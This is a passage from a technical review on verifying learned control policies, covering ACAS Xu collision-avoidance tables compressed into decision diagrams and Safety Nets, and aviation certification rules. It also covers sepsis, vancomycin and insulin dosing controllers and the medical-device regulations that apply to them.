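For use on an aircraft, Boniol and colleagues translate the diagrams into about 1.5 million lines of C code and compare the code's output with every entry of the tables. On four small embedded computers, the code averaged 3 to 8 microseconds per decision. The slowest decision took 5.8 milliseconds, which is fast for a system that updates its advisory about once a second. On a programmable chip, no decision took more than 2.2 microseconds, but one diagram used over 70% of the on-chip memory, so the five diagrams would not all fit on it at once.

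The diagrams are a form of policy extraction, but they do not make the policy readable, because nobody could follow half a million nodes, most of which test a single bit of a grid number.

### A network with a list of its errors

Christensen and colleagues' Safety Net combines a trained network with a stored list of every grid point where the network is wrong, along with the correct advisory for each. At run time, a program returns the stored advisory if the current grid point is in the list and the network's advisory otherwise. For example, if a network is right at 97 of 100 grid points, the list has three entries and the combination is right at all 100.

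Construction is simple because the set of grid points is finite. Christensen and colleagues train the network on all of them, then check it on all of them. Memorization is harmless here because there are no new grid points to handle. Testing a network on its own training data is normally a mistake because it does not show how the network handles new cases. Even a poor network gives correct results, but it needs a longer list.

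The best networks had three to five hidden layers with 50 to 100 neurons each. They also did better when they learned only which advisory is best instead of every advisory's score. Angles were a problem, probably because bearings of −180° and 180° are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the input range.

Christensen and colleagues built Safety Nets for two open-source research systems. One gives turn advisories and the other gives climb and descent advisories.

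| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Average share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the error list | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain list of advisories, one byte per grid point | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

The last row gives the size of a plain list of the advisories for these two research systems, calculated from the number of grid points. Such a list would be smaller than either Safety Net and equally exact. Christensen and colleagues compare the sizes of the Safety Nets with at least 4 GiB for ACAS X, a much larger system whose table also stores scores.

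Better storage could change the comparison. Each entry in the vertical system's list currently takes about 280 bytes, although 17 would be enough. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a compact format would reduce the whole vertical system to about 20 MiB. They also estimate that each part of the full ACAS Xu system would have about 1.2 billion states, so a plain list would take over a gigabyte per part. A Safety Net might then save space, but only if the network's error rate stays low on a much more complicated policy.

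The research systems are far simpler than the real ones. The horizontal system fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second (about 118 knots), whereas the standards cover speeds up to 600 knots. It covers distances up to 56,000 feet, compared with about 85,000 in the standard. The vertical system covers climb and descent rates up to 6,000 feet per minute, compared with 10,000 in the standard. Christensen and colleagues present their results as a demonstration of the method, not as an estimate of a certified system's size.

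### Between the grid points and among several intruders

Both exact methods guarantee the right advisory only at grid points, but real aircraft are almost never exactly on one. Boniol and colleagues describe a system that uses the nearest grid point. Christensen and colleagues also use the nearest point in their Safety Nets, but note that the original table-based implementations interpolate between the scores of neighbouring points.

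Nearest-point lookup and interpolation can give different advisories. Suppose that at one grid point the costs of a left turn, "clear of conflict" and a right turn are 0, 5 and 12, and that at the next point they are 12, 5 and 0. Between these points, the nearest-point rule always gives a turn. Interpolation halfway between them gives costs of 6, 5 and 6, so the lowest-cost advisory is "clear of conflict", which is not the best advisory at either grid point. A compressed table without costs cannot reproduce this, so it is an exact copy of the operational system only if that system uses the nearest point.

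The nearest point can also be some distance from the actual state. The horizontal research system has 41 bearings from −180° to 180°, or one every 9° if they are evenly spaced. An intruder up to 4.5° off the nose is then treated as straight ahead, which at a distance of 50,000 feet is a sideways error of up to about 3,900 feet.

An earlier Safety Net for ACAS Xu, from 2021, did cover the states between grid points. Its developers divided the states into boxes, used network verifiers to check whether the network's advisories were consistent with the table's throughout each box, and stored the boxes that failed. Christensen and colleagues report that this covered only one value of the time until loss of vertical separation and one speed for each aircraft, and that even this required 304,000 boxes. The networks took 122 to 218 MB, and the lists of failed boxes took less than 0.2 MB.

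Diagrams that store only the best advisory also fall short when there are several intruders, because ACAS Xu then has to combine the costs of each advisory over all of them. If a left turn costs 5 and a right turn 6 for one intruder, and 100 and 8 for another, a right turn is the better compromise. The diagram gives "left" for the first intruder and "right" for the second, with no way to tell which matters more. Boniol and colleagues estimate that storing the costs would take about 15 more bits per state and make the diagrams much larger. They suggest saving space by treating the large regions that are always clear of conflict separately.

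### Properties that fail on the tables

Because one diagram holds the whole table, checking a property needs no special solver. A program builds a second diagram for the states the property covers and a third for the advisories it permits, then searches for a covered state where the table gives a forbidden advisory. If there is none, the property holds at every grid point. Otherwise, each state it finds is a counterexample that engineers can look up in the original table.

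Four of the ten Reluplex properties fail on at least one table. Of the 46 pairings of a property with a table it applies to, 10 fail.

| Property | Content in the original study | Fails when the previous advisory was |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score of "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Clear of conflict, strong left or strong right |
| 2 | In similar encounters, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Clear of conflict, strong left or strong right |
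| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is a strong right turn | Weak right or strong right |
| 7 | If the vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | Weak left or weak right |

Boniol and colleagues interpret this as a discrepancy between what Reluplex proved about the networks and what the tables contain, but the details weaken that interpretation. Properties 1 and 2 concern scores, which the diagrams don't store, so the check must have used a version that concerns only the advisory. Its failure does not contradict a proof about scores. The Reluplex study examined Properties 5 and 7 on one network each, both for encounters where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict". Both properties hold on the matching table and fail only where the aircraft is already turning, which the study did not examine.

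The failures still matter because the reference system breaks rules that seemed obviously right to the experts who wrote them. Either the rules are too simple or the table is wrong in those states. Property 5 could be too simple. An aircraft already turning right may need only a weaker turn to stay clear, and the table accounts for this because its costs cover the whole encounter. But the table could also be wrong if its model or costs are wrong, and nobody can review 449 million entries by eye.

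Engineers can examine such a case by comparing the costs. If the table's cost for a weak right turn is only slightly lower than for a strong one, the rule is probably too strict, and they can add an exception for aircraft that are already turning. If the difference is large, they can simulate the encounter with a more detailed model. If the table's advisory leads to a smaller separation than the strong turn in that simulation, the designers should correct the costs or probabilities and recompute the table. Editing only that entry would leave the same fault in neighbouring entries, which come from the same model.

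The table and the properties therefore serve different purposes. The table is a good specification for compression because it gives the required output for every grid point, and Christensen and colleagues call it the formal ground truth. The properties are a check on the table itself. An exact copy reproduces every fault in the table, so a perfect match with the table is no evidence that the copy satisfies the properties.

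### Why agreement with the table does not rule out collisions

Even a faultless table does not prevent every collision. Dynamic programming minimizes expected cost, and the best available advisory may still leave some risk. In the small example, two aircraft with a separation of 0 and two steps to go have a 1% chance of colliding under the best policy, because each turn has a 10% chance of failing.

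The true risk also depends on how well the model matches reality. In the concept of operations that Christensen and colleagues adopt, the pilot first judges whether the advisory is safe to carry out, and the two aircraft do not coordinate. The model's probabilities can be inaccurate for an encounter in which the pilot reacts late, the intruder turns unexpectedly or a position report is wrong.

A proof that the aircraft stay apart must be closed-loop, with an environment model that covers both aircraft and the pilot's response. Julian and Kochenderfer have proved such properties for the networks of the two research systems, but Boniol and colleagues cite a 2022 study that found the network version of an early ACAS Xu prototype unsafe. Using an exact copy of the table removes the network's errors but not the errors in the environment model.

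### The approval route

Aviation grades software by development assurance level, from A for functions whose failure could be catastrophic to E for those whose failure would not affect safety. Higher levels require more evidence. Collision avoidance belongs near the top of the scale, and the new rules on machine learning do not yet cover those levels.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work with them, and Unmanned Airspace reported that reinforcement learning would follow. The comment period closed in March 2026. As of September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA had not yet responded to the comments, and a second proposal applying the framework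 to individual areas of aviation was still to come.

EASA's concept papers are guidance, not law, but they indicate what the agency will expect. Proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) released in June, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which people may have little or no part in the operation as it happens. A drone that carries out its own avoidance manoeuvres could count as advanced automation. Comments closed on 12 August 2026, and the text is not final.

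EASA has not decided how far formal proof will count towards approval. In *IPC Project ForMuLA*, EASA and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace looked for ways to use formal methods to show that a learned component meets its requirements. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe formal analysis of neural networks as one method the agency is exploring as acceptable evidence.

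An exhaustive check, as used for Safety Nets, could meet one of EASA's objectives. Issue 02 of the agency's concept paper (2024) calls for a measurable limit on how much worse a network performs on new inputs than on its training data. Limits from statistical theory are usually too loose to be useful. Christensen and colleagues argue that the gap is zero for a Safety Net because they have checked every grid point. Proposed Issue 03 splits the objective into a limit derived in advance and a check afterwards. A Safety Net meets the second part, but the first would still rely on the loose theory. The argument also applies only to grid points, and real encounters pass between them.

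Industry standards are also unfinished. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE is writing ED-324, also called ARP6983, on developing aviation systems with machine learning. The committee's August 2025 presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), limited the first issue to level C and below and to supervised learning that stops before deployment. The committee left reinforcement learning to a second issue and planned to publish the first in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* now lists 31 December 2026 as the target for the first issue and 30 June 2027 for a separate report on reinforcement learning and the gaps it exposes in the standard.

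The limit on assurance levels could exclude the Safety Net even though the net is exact. The method is in scope because learning to copy a table is supervised learning, but collision-avoidance functions above level C are out of scope. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA, too, will at first accept no learned components at levels A or B, and that regulators do not relax their requirements just because a network is one part of a larger system. A decision diagram contains no learned component, so engineers could develop it as conventional software under DO-178C, the established standard, which has a supplement on formal methods, DO-333. This may be a bigger advantage than the few megabytes that the diagram saves.

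The position of a tree extracted from a reinforcement learning policy is less clear. It runs as ordinary code, but DO-178C expects engineers to trace code back to requirements, and a threshold learned in training does not come from a requirement. If there is a reference table, the requirement is to match it; otherwise, engineers would need to show that the whole tree satisfies a set of written requirements. EASA (2026) suggests in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that AI tools may need no qualification of their own if someone fully and independently verifies their output. A network that only helps to produce a tree could count as such a tool.

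The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works from individual applications instead of general rules. Its first agreed method for approving a neural network concerned a level D Collins Aerospace function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is worried that ED-324 emphasizes the development process more than evaluation of the finished product. A proof about a deployed tree or diagram is evidence about the finished product, so it would suit the FAA's approach.

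The FAA's report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) covers work from 2021 to 2024. It recommends new standards and certification processes for AI, and it assesses run-time assurance, in which a monitor supervises the learned component while it operates. Its summary does not mention reinforcement learning or formal methods.

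### Where no reference table exists

Most aviation functions have no equivalent of the ACAS Xu tables, so there is nothing for the two exact methods to reproduce. If the state is small, engineers can compute a table themselves. Four quantities with 41 values each give 2.8 million states, which is easy to compute. Seven give 195 billion, which is why ACAS Xu's designers used coarser grids for some quantities. The calculation also needs a trustworthy model of the encounter, and designers often turn to reinforcement learning because they lack one.

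Otherwise, written properties have to replace the table as the specification. Researchers at Collins Aerospace and Boeing used the verifier Marabou to check a collision-avoidance network (Cofer, 2023). They confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. They also found that it does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. The check found this fault because someone had written a property that covered it, whereas a full table would have exposed any wrong decision at a grid point, even one nobody had anticipated.

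A proof about an extracted tree covers every state within the limits of each leaf box, while a comparison with a table covers only the grid points. The tree can also be much smaller than half a million nodes once exact agreement is no longer the goal. The weakness of such a proof is that its list of properties may be incomplete. For collision avoidance, the list would have to cover encounters in which the aircraft is already turning, because Properties 5 and 7 failed there. A closed-loop proof could then test the list, since a collision in which every decision satisfied the listed properties would show that one is missing.

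Functions that rely on cameras are harder to specify, because nobody can write down limits on millions of pixels that define "a runway ahead". In a July 2026 report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues build a safety argument for a learned runway-alignment system at level A. They use the Overarching Properties, a general framework with three conditions: the written requirements must express what people want from the system, the system must meet those requirements, and any extra behaviour must be harmless. For ACAS Xu, an exact copy of the table would help establish the second condition, but the failed properties raise doubts about the first. Where there is no table, engineers have to argue for all three separately.

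*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS, an existing method for safety arguments about machine learning, to reinforcement learning and demonstrates it on a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding. An aircraft would also need a fallback for states that no proof covers. A cruise-altitude adviser can give no advice in those states and leave the choice to the pilot. Collision avoidance has no such safe default, so its fallback has to be a second, separately verified avoidance policy.

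## Medicine

Doctors have no table for sepsis treatment like the one for collision avoidance, which gives the best advisory at every grid point. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* that patients respond very differently to the same treatment and that doctors have not agreed on a universal one. Verification therefore relies on a model estimated from hospital records, and any error in that model affects every proof.

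### A complete check of a sepsis model

Choudhary and colleagues built the ICU-Sepsis benchmark by sorting four-hour blocks from about 17,000 patient records into 713 groups. For each group and each of the 25 dose combinations, they calculated how often patients moved to each of the other groups and used these frequencies as probabilities. The benchmark's states are these groups and three others, which mark survival, death and the end of the episode. Gross added a starting state that sends simulated patients into the groups in the same proportions as at admission, bringing the total to 717.

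The model checker Storm can find both the best and the worst results over all possible policies. In the table, severe organ dysfunction means a score in the top quarter on SOFA, a standard scale of organ failure. Lactate rises when tissues lack oxygen.

| Outcome in the model | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 63.3% | 87.51% |
| Survival without ever having severe organ dysfunction | 29.9% | 46.7% |
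| Severe organ dysfunction together with high lactate | 20.5% | 41.5% |

Gross also calculated that at least 52.7% of patients have low blood pressure at some point, whatever the policy. "Low" means in the bottom quarter of values, not below a clinical limit. The figure includes those who arrive with low blood pressure, so it partly reflects patients' condition on admission.

The 63.3% lower bound on survival is the worst result of treatments that doctors often gave, and a faulty controller could do far worse with a real patient. Choudhary and colleagues kept a dose combination for a group only if doctors had given it about 20 times or more. For every rarer combination, the model uses the average effect of the common ones, so an overdose that no doctor would give has the same effect in the model as ordinary treatment. A policy that picks doses at random achieves 78% survival in this model,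 the same as the doctors' estimated policy.

Gross's network, which has four layers of 512 neurons, first learned to imitate an optimal policy from the model checker Storm, then trained on 25,000 simulated patients under a shield. The shield replaced any suboptimal dose with a random choice from the optimal doses for that state. The network reached 87.51% survival, exactly the maximum. But its training never included the result of a suboptimal dose, so the score shows only that it learned an answer Storm already had. Without such help, the best algorithms that Choudhary and colleagues tested reached about 86% after hundreds of thousands of simulated patients.

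Verification also shows how the trained policy treats patients. The policy gives no treatment in 32.4% of states. About 21.6% of patients survive without ever receiving fluids or vasopressors, 54.1% receive the maximum fluid dose without vasopressors at some point, and 10.3% receive the maximum dose of both at some point. A doctor could compare these figures with normal practice, which the survival rate alone does not allow.

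### What the reliance on fluid doses can show

Gross used two methods to find which of the 47 features the policy depends on. One cuts a feature's connections to the network and recalculates survival. The other shuffles a feature's values among the states and counts how often the chosen dose changes. In both, the most important feature was the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours, which ranked first in 93.4% of states. Gross concludes that the policy may continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition, and that this could fail outside the model.

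The model's representation of patients allows a less alarming explanation. For each group of patients, the network received the same 47 averages every time, never an individual patient's data, so it only had to learn one action for each of 713 fixed inputs. Any feature that distinguishes the groups is enough to do this.

Suppose one group of patients has high lactate and has just received a lot of fluid, while another has low lactate and has received little. The best action is more fluid for the first group and none for the second. A network that uses only lactate and a network that uses only the previous dose make the same choices, so Storm calculates the same survival for both. They would choose differently for a patient with high lactate who has received little fluid, but the model Storm checks has no such state. The ranking shows which feature the network uses to recognize a group, but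 not whether the network would treat real patients wrongly.

Shuffling has a related weakness because it combines one group's fluid dose with another group's blood pressure and lactate, which can produce a patient unlike any in the model. The previous dose may also predict the best action well for a harmless reason, since the model includes only doses that doctors often gave, and doctors often continue a dose.

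How much this matters depends on how a hospital would use the policy. If software assigned each patient to the nearest group and looked up the dose, the network would serve only as a list of 713 actions, and its reliance on any feature would make no difference. If the software gave the network the patient's own readings, the network would receive inputs that Gross did not verify, and the warning would apply in full. Researchers could test for the problem by finding recorded patients in similar condition who received different doses, then checking whether the recommendation changes with the previous dose alone.

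### How an error in the model changes a proved bound

Gross explains the modelling language with a toy example that also shows how fragile a bound can be. Under treatment A, a patient survives with a probability of 0.3 and otherwise enters a second stage of illness. Under treatment B, the patient enters the second stage with a probability of 0.4 and otherwise dies. In the second stage, 80% of patients survive. The probabilities of survival are

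A: 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86
B: 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32

A model checker would prove that survival lies between 32% and 86% under every policy. Treatment A would meet a specification that requires at least 85% survival.

If the 80% comes from 20 recorded patients, 16 of whom survived, the 95% confidence interval for the true survival rate is about 58% to 92%.

| True survival in the second stage | Survival under treatment A | Meets the 85% requirement |
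|---|---|---|
| 58% | 70.6% | No |
| 75% | 82.5% | No |
| 80% | 86.0% | Yes |
| 92% | 94.4% | Yes |

The calculation is correct in every row. Treatment A fails if the true rate is below 78.6%, so an error of 1.5 percentage points is enough to reverse the result.

Small errors also accumulate over a long stay. Patients in the records averaged about 13 four-hour blocks. With a 1% risk of death in each block, 87.8% of patients survive 13 blocks, and with a 2% risk, 76.9% do.

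Searching for the best policy adds another bias, because it favours treatments that look good by chance. Suppose ten treatments all have a true survival rate of 80%, and the records contain 20 patients for each. The highest recorded survival rate among them will average about 93%. This bias may explain some of the gap between the doctors' 78% and the optimal 87.5%. To get better estimates, Choudhary and colleagues raised the minimum number of cases to 20, from five in earlier work.

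Engineers can allow for sampling error by proving the result for a range of probabilities, as in the heating example with uncertain gains and losses. Here that would guarantee only about 71% survival. Using a range doesn't correct for confounding, where something that influences the choice of treatment also influences the outcome. For example, doctors give strong drugs to the sickest patients. In the following invented group, the drug raises survival by five percentage points for everyone.

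| Condition | Survivors with the drug | Survivors without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 44 of 80 (55%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Mild | 19 of 20 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| All | 63 of 100 (63%) | 82 of 100 (82%) |

If the recorded features don't distinguish severe from mild cases, the model puts both in the same state. The drug then seems to lower survival by 19 points, and a model checker would prove that withholding it is optimal. More records of the same kind would only make the wrong estimate more precise. In the heated room, unmeasured heat in the walls makes forecasts worse, but the controller, unlike a doctor, can try an action and observe the result.

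### Judging a policy by past patients

The usual way to estimate a policy's value from past records is importance sampling, which gives each patient a weight. The weight is the product over all decisions of

probability that the new policy chooses the recorded dose ÷ probability that doctors choose it

Suppose the new policy recommends exactly one dose at each decision, and doctors choose that dose half the time. After six decisions in one day, a patient whose doctors followed the policy every time has a weight of 2⁶ = 64, and every other patient has a weight of zero. Only about one patient in 64 therefore contributes to the estimate. If doctors choose the recommended dose one time in five, only about one in 15,625 does.

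The effective sample size measures how many patients an estimate effectively depends on. It is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. Four patients with weights of 10, 1, 1 and 0 have an effective sample size of 144 ÷ 102, or about 1.4.

A policy therefore has to agree with doctors to be testable. In *From Black Box to Bedside* (2025), Lan, Yu and Charles trained networks on intensive-care records to give a Q-value for each dose. Their first network agreed with the doctors on 23.1% of decisions. Adding a training term that rewards imitating the doctors raised this to 90.6% without lowering the policy's estimated value. If agreement were independent from one decision to the next, doctors would match the first network on six decisions in a row about once in 6,600 times, and the second 55% of the time.

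Lan and colleagues extracted shallow decision trees from the networks only after this, so the trees did not cause the rise in agreement. The trees had a fidelity of at least 0.998, which suggests that the networks' policies were simple. A tree needs at least 25 leaves, and so at least one path of five tests, to use all 25 dose combinations. A faithful tree also reproduces whatever the network learned from confounded records.

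A tree can also model doctors without a network in between. *POETREE* (Pace and Chan, 2022) fits trees to doctors' recorded decisions and lets the trees change as a patient's history grows. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Rao and colleagues, 2026) fits a tree that predicts what doctors do, then uses it as a policy that recommends the most common treatment in each leaf. In a variant, the doctor picks among the two or three most common treatments.

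Matsson and colleagues tested this on 11,482 sepsis patients, using up to 24 hours of each record and repeating the analysis with 50 random splits of the data. Patients score 100 if they survive and −100 if they die, so the doctors' average of 71.6 means 85.8% of patients survived.

| Sepsis policy | Estimated value | Middle half of the 50 estimates | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 71.6 | 70.7 to 72.2 | 2,297 |
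| Most common treatment | 74.1 | 66.8 to 82.9 | 64 |
| One of the three most common | 75.1 | 73.7 to 76.6 | 629 |
| The one of these three with the best past outcomes | 85.3 | 68.5 to 95.5 | 7 |
| Deep Q-learning | 89.3 | 70.9 to 98.9 | 1.7 |
| Random treatment | 97.9 | 59.7 to 99.6 | 1.6 |

Random treatment has the highest estimate, which is absurd. That estimate rests on one or two patients at a time, and since most patients survived, it is usually near 100. The deep Q-learning policy's estimate of 89.3 has little more evidence behind it. A paper that reported only the estimated values would have ranked the policies almost in reverse order of the evidence for them.

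The policies based on common treatments have more support, but their advantage in sepsis is small. Choosing among the three most common treatments gained 3.5 points, which means that about 1.8 more patients in 100 would survive, if the records contain every factor that influenced both treatment and outcome. The evidence is better for rheumatoid arthritis, a chronic joint disease with months between decisions. The most common treatment there had an effective sample size of 406, against 779 for the doctors' own policy, and disease activity was 1.8 points lower on a scale where 10 separates low from moderate activity.

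The trees predicted the doctors' decisions about as well as a neural network that read each patient's full history. On a scale where random guessing scores 50 and perfect prediction scores 100, a single tree scored 86.9 for sepsis and the network scored 88.1. For arthritis, the best combination of trees scored 94.9 and the network scored 91.8.

By design, this method's policy recommends only treatments that doctors gave to similar patients. Matsson and colleagues contrast it with the network of Raghu and colleagues, which recommended lower vasopressor doses for severely ill patients than doctors gave. Confounding like that in the invented example could produce such advice, and doctors had no way to check whether it had. But a policy built from common practice also copies common mistakes. Choosing the treatment with the best past outcomes could correct some of them, but Matsson and colleagues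 warn that unrecorded factors may make that variant look better than it is.

### Writing a specification for care

Defining a correct sepsis dose is much harder than stating that a room above 23.5 °C must get cooling. Death is an unambiguous failure, but it comes days or weeks after the decisions that contributed to it, and a patient may survive poor treatment or die despite good treatment.

Some rules can still be written for single decisions. Choudhary and colleagues note that vasopressor doses should change gradually, because abrupt changes can cause high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat. On the benchmark's scale of five dose levels, a rule could limit each change to one level. If a leaf covers patients whose previous level was between 0 and 2 and recommends level 3, it breaks the rule for previous levels of 0 and 1. A leaf-box check would find this violation, and adding a test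 on the previous dose would repair it.

A controller that ignores the last dose cannot follow this rule, so the sepsis network's reliance on previous doses is not necessarily a fault. The rule would need exceptions, since a patient in sudden shock may need a large increase at once. Only doctors can write such exceptions, and they may disagree.

### Dosing with a drug model and a limit

Dosing is easier to verify when the drug's level in the body has an accepted limit. *Vancomycert* concerns the antibiotic vancomycin, which can damage the kidneys at high concentrations and fail to cure the infection at low ones. A neural network reads the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and chooses a dose every 12 hours. The proof needs the network to satisfy one condition:

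current concentration + highest rise that the new dose can cause ≤ toxic limit

Between doses, the drug already in the blood only declines, so a concentration that starts below the limit is still below it at the next dose. The same argument applies to every later dose. A network verifier checks the condition, and the proof assistant Rocq checks the rest of the proof. This avoids tracking sets of states through time.

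The proof assumes that the body behaves like a single container that removes the drug at a fixed rate. Suppose the limit is 20 mg per litre, the current concentration is 12, and the model predicts that each gram raises it by 10. The largest safe dose is then 0.8 g. If the patient's real volume is 20% smaller than the model assumes, each gram raises the concentration by 12.5, and the same dose raises it to 22, which is above the limit. The condition also rules out only overdoses, so a network that never gives any antibiotic would pass. The training data were synthetic.

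The international target for people with type 1 diabetes is to keep at least 70% of glucose readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Low glucose is a more urgent danger than high glucose because an insulin pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered. *GUIDE* (2026) notes that researchers develop and test most learned insulin controllers on the UVA/Padova simulator, a set of virtual patients that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted.

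Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Safety Tube*, prove that their controller, a set of formulas that involves no learning, always keeps glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The proof models glucose, insulin in the blood, and the delayed effect of that insulin. At the upper limit, the insulin effect must outweigh the largest possible rise from a meal. At the lower limit, the pump is off, and the body's tendency to return to its resting glucose level must outweigh the insulin that is still active. For an average patient with a resting level of 80 mg/dL, that tendency is only 0.028 × 10 = 0.28 mg/dL per minute at the lower limit, so the controller must never let much insulin build up.

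The proof holds for every patient whose characteristics lie within stated ranges and for every meal up to a stated size. In 300 simulations with the three-quantity model, glucose never left the range. Singh and colleagues then ran the controller on a simulator with 13 quantities. Six virtual patients who ate three meals a day had glucose in range 93.4% of the time, above 180 mg/dL for the other 6.6%, and never below 70. Time in range was well above the clinical target, but the theorem guaranteed 100%, so the guarantee did not hold on the more detailed model.

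The theorem also assumes a fixed limit on the error in estimating the patient's state. Singh and colleagues set the limit at three standard deviations. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, and the controller took a reading every five minutes, the error in at least one estimated quantity would exceed the limit roughly once a day or more.

Differences between patients cause similar failures in learned controllers. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* trained policies with eight algorithms designed to respect safety limits. Those that met the limits on the training patients often broke them on new virtual patients. Adding the predictive shield described earlier raised time in range by 13–14% for strong policies.

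That shield does not prove safety, because it makes risky doses less likely but does not rule them out, and its predictions have no proven error limit. It also switches off its predictive check when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because noise there caused too many corrections. This leaves the decision to the policy in a range that includes low glucose.

*GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand et al., 2024) limits a learned controller with a simpler one, and seven people with type 1 diabetes have used it. A learned model predicts the patient's needs and proposes a dose every five minutes. A conventional controller, which reacts only to current measurements, calculates its own dose. The system compares the two controllers' totals over the past three hours and lets the learned model's exceed the other by at most three hours' worth of background insulin. For someone who needs one unit an hour,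 the limit is three units. If the learned model's total is already 2.8 units higher and it proposes another 0.5, the pump delivers only 0.2 of it. Without a meal, the extra insulin can still lower glucose too far, but the body's own glucose production offsets the excess over the next few hours.

Venugopalan and colleagues proved that their core dosing function, which is 25 lines of code, is correct. The corresponding function in OpenAPS, an established open-source system, has 1,192 lines and 90 branches. The proof shows that the code computes the intended formula, but not that the formula suits a particular person. The limit holds for any learned model, even a malicious one, so users can replace the model without a new proof.

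Sarkar extracts a policy by training language models to imitate a reinforcement learning controller and explain each dose in words. Sarkar argues that a decision tree with the same behaviour might need thousands of nodes, and that doctors could verify such a tree but not read it. The controllers compared as follows on ten virtual adults, where a failure is a glucose level below 40 or above 600 mg/dL.

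| Controller | Told about meals | Time in range | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard clinical calculation | Yes | 69.8% | 0.35% |
| Reinforcement learning | No | 69.1% | 2.79% |
| Best language model | No | 73.5% | 1.60% |

The comparison is weak evidence. Sarkar describes the data as "synthesized from simulated clinical metrics", and the gain of 4.4 points over the reinforcement learning controller is about one standard error if each of the ten patients counts once. For adolescents, the gain was 0.6 points, and the clinical calculation did better than both. In adults, the language model also failed more than four times as often as the clinical calculation, though it had no information about meals.

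In this design, safety depends on a separate layer of fixed rules. One limits the total insulin still active in the body. Another blocks extra insulin when glucose is low and falling fast, for instance below 100 mg/dL and dropping by more than 2 mg/dL per minute. These rules test a few named quantities, like a small decision tree, so a leaf-box check could prove that no dose breaks them. Neither the check nor the model's written explanations would show that a patient's glucose stays in range.

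### Rules for medical devices

In the United States, the rules depend on whether software advises a doctor or acts by itself. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some advisory software from regulation as a medical device, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The software must meet four criteria, which the CITI Program outlines:

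1. It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns of measurements.
2. It works with medical information, such as patient data and trusted clinical references.
3. It supports the clinician's decision without driving it.
4. It lets the clinician understand the reasons for a recommendation.

Software that advises patients or caregivers directly generally counts as a device.

The FDA's January 2026 guidance on clinical decision support software replaced a 2022 version. According to National Law Review, the FDA no longer lists use in time-critical decisions as enough by itself to make software fail the third criterion. In *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, Katten still expects the FDA to regulate software that issues time-critical directives, so a sepsis tool that makes urgent recommendations may not be exempt. According to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated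 Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*, the FDA also says it will not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets all the other criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision does not fundamentally change the FDA's approach.

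An extracted tree could help with the fourth criterion, because a doctor can follow the tests that led to a dose. This works only if the tree makes the recommendation, since a tree that only explains a network may give reasons the network did not use. Even a readable sepsis tree could fail the first criterion if it analysed trends from a bedside monitor.

A closed-loop insulin controller is a medical device because it acts without a doctor approving each dose. US regulations place software that calculates doses for compatible pumps and sensors in class II, the middle of three risk classes, with special requirements that include clinical data representing the intended users, tests of how people use the device, and secure communication with the pump and sensor. A proof about the controller can support an application but cannot replace the clinical data.

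Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in force since December 2022, lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan for later changes to a device. In its guidance for devices with AI, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for testing them, and an assessment of their risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Such plans suit extraction well because a manufacturer could plan to retrain the network on new data, extract a new tree, and release it only if it passes the same leaf-box checks and clinical performance tests as the old one.

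The European Union has no equivalent exemption for readable software. Its Medical Device Regulation of 2017 classifies software that informs treatment decisions by the harm a wrong decision could cause. Software whose errors could lead to death or irreversible harm is in class III, the highest, so a sepsis dosing tree would probably be in that class even if a doctor approved every dose. Closed-loop systems that use their own measurements to determine treatment are also in class III. An independent organization, called a notified body, must assess a class III device before sale and approve later changes that could affect its safety or performance.

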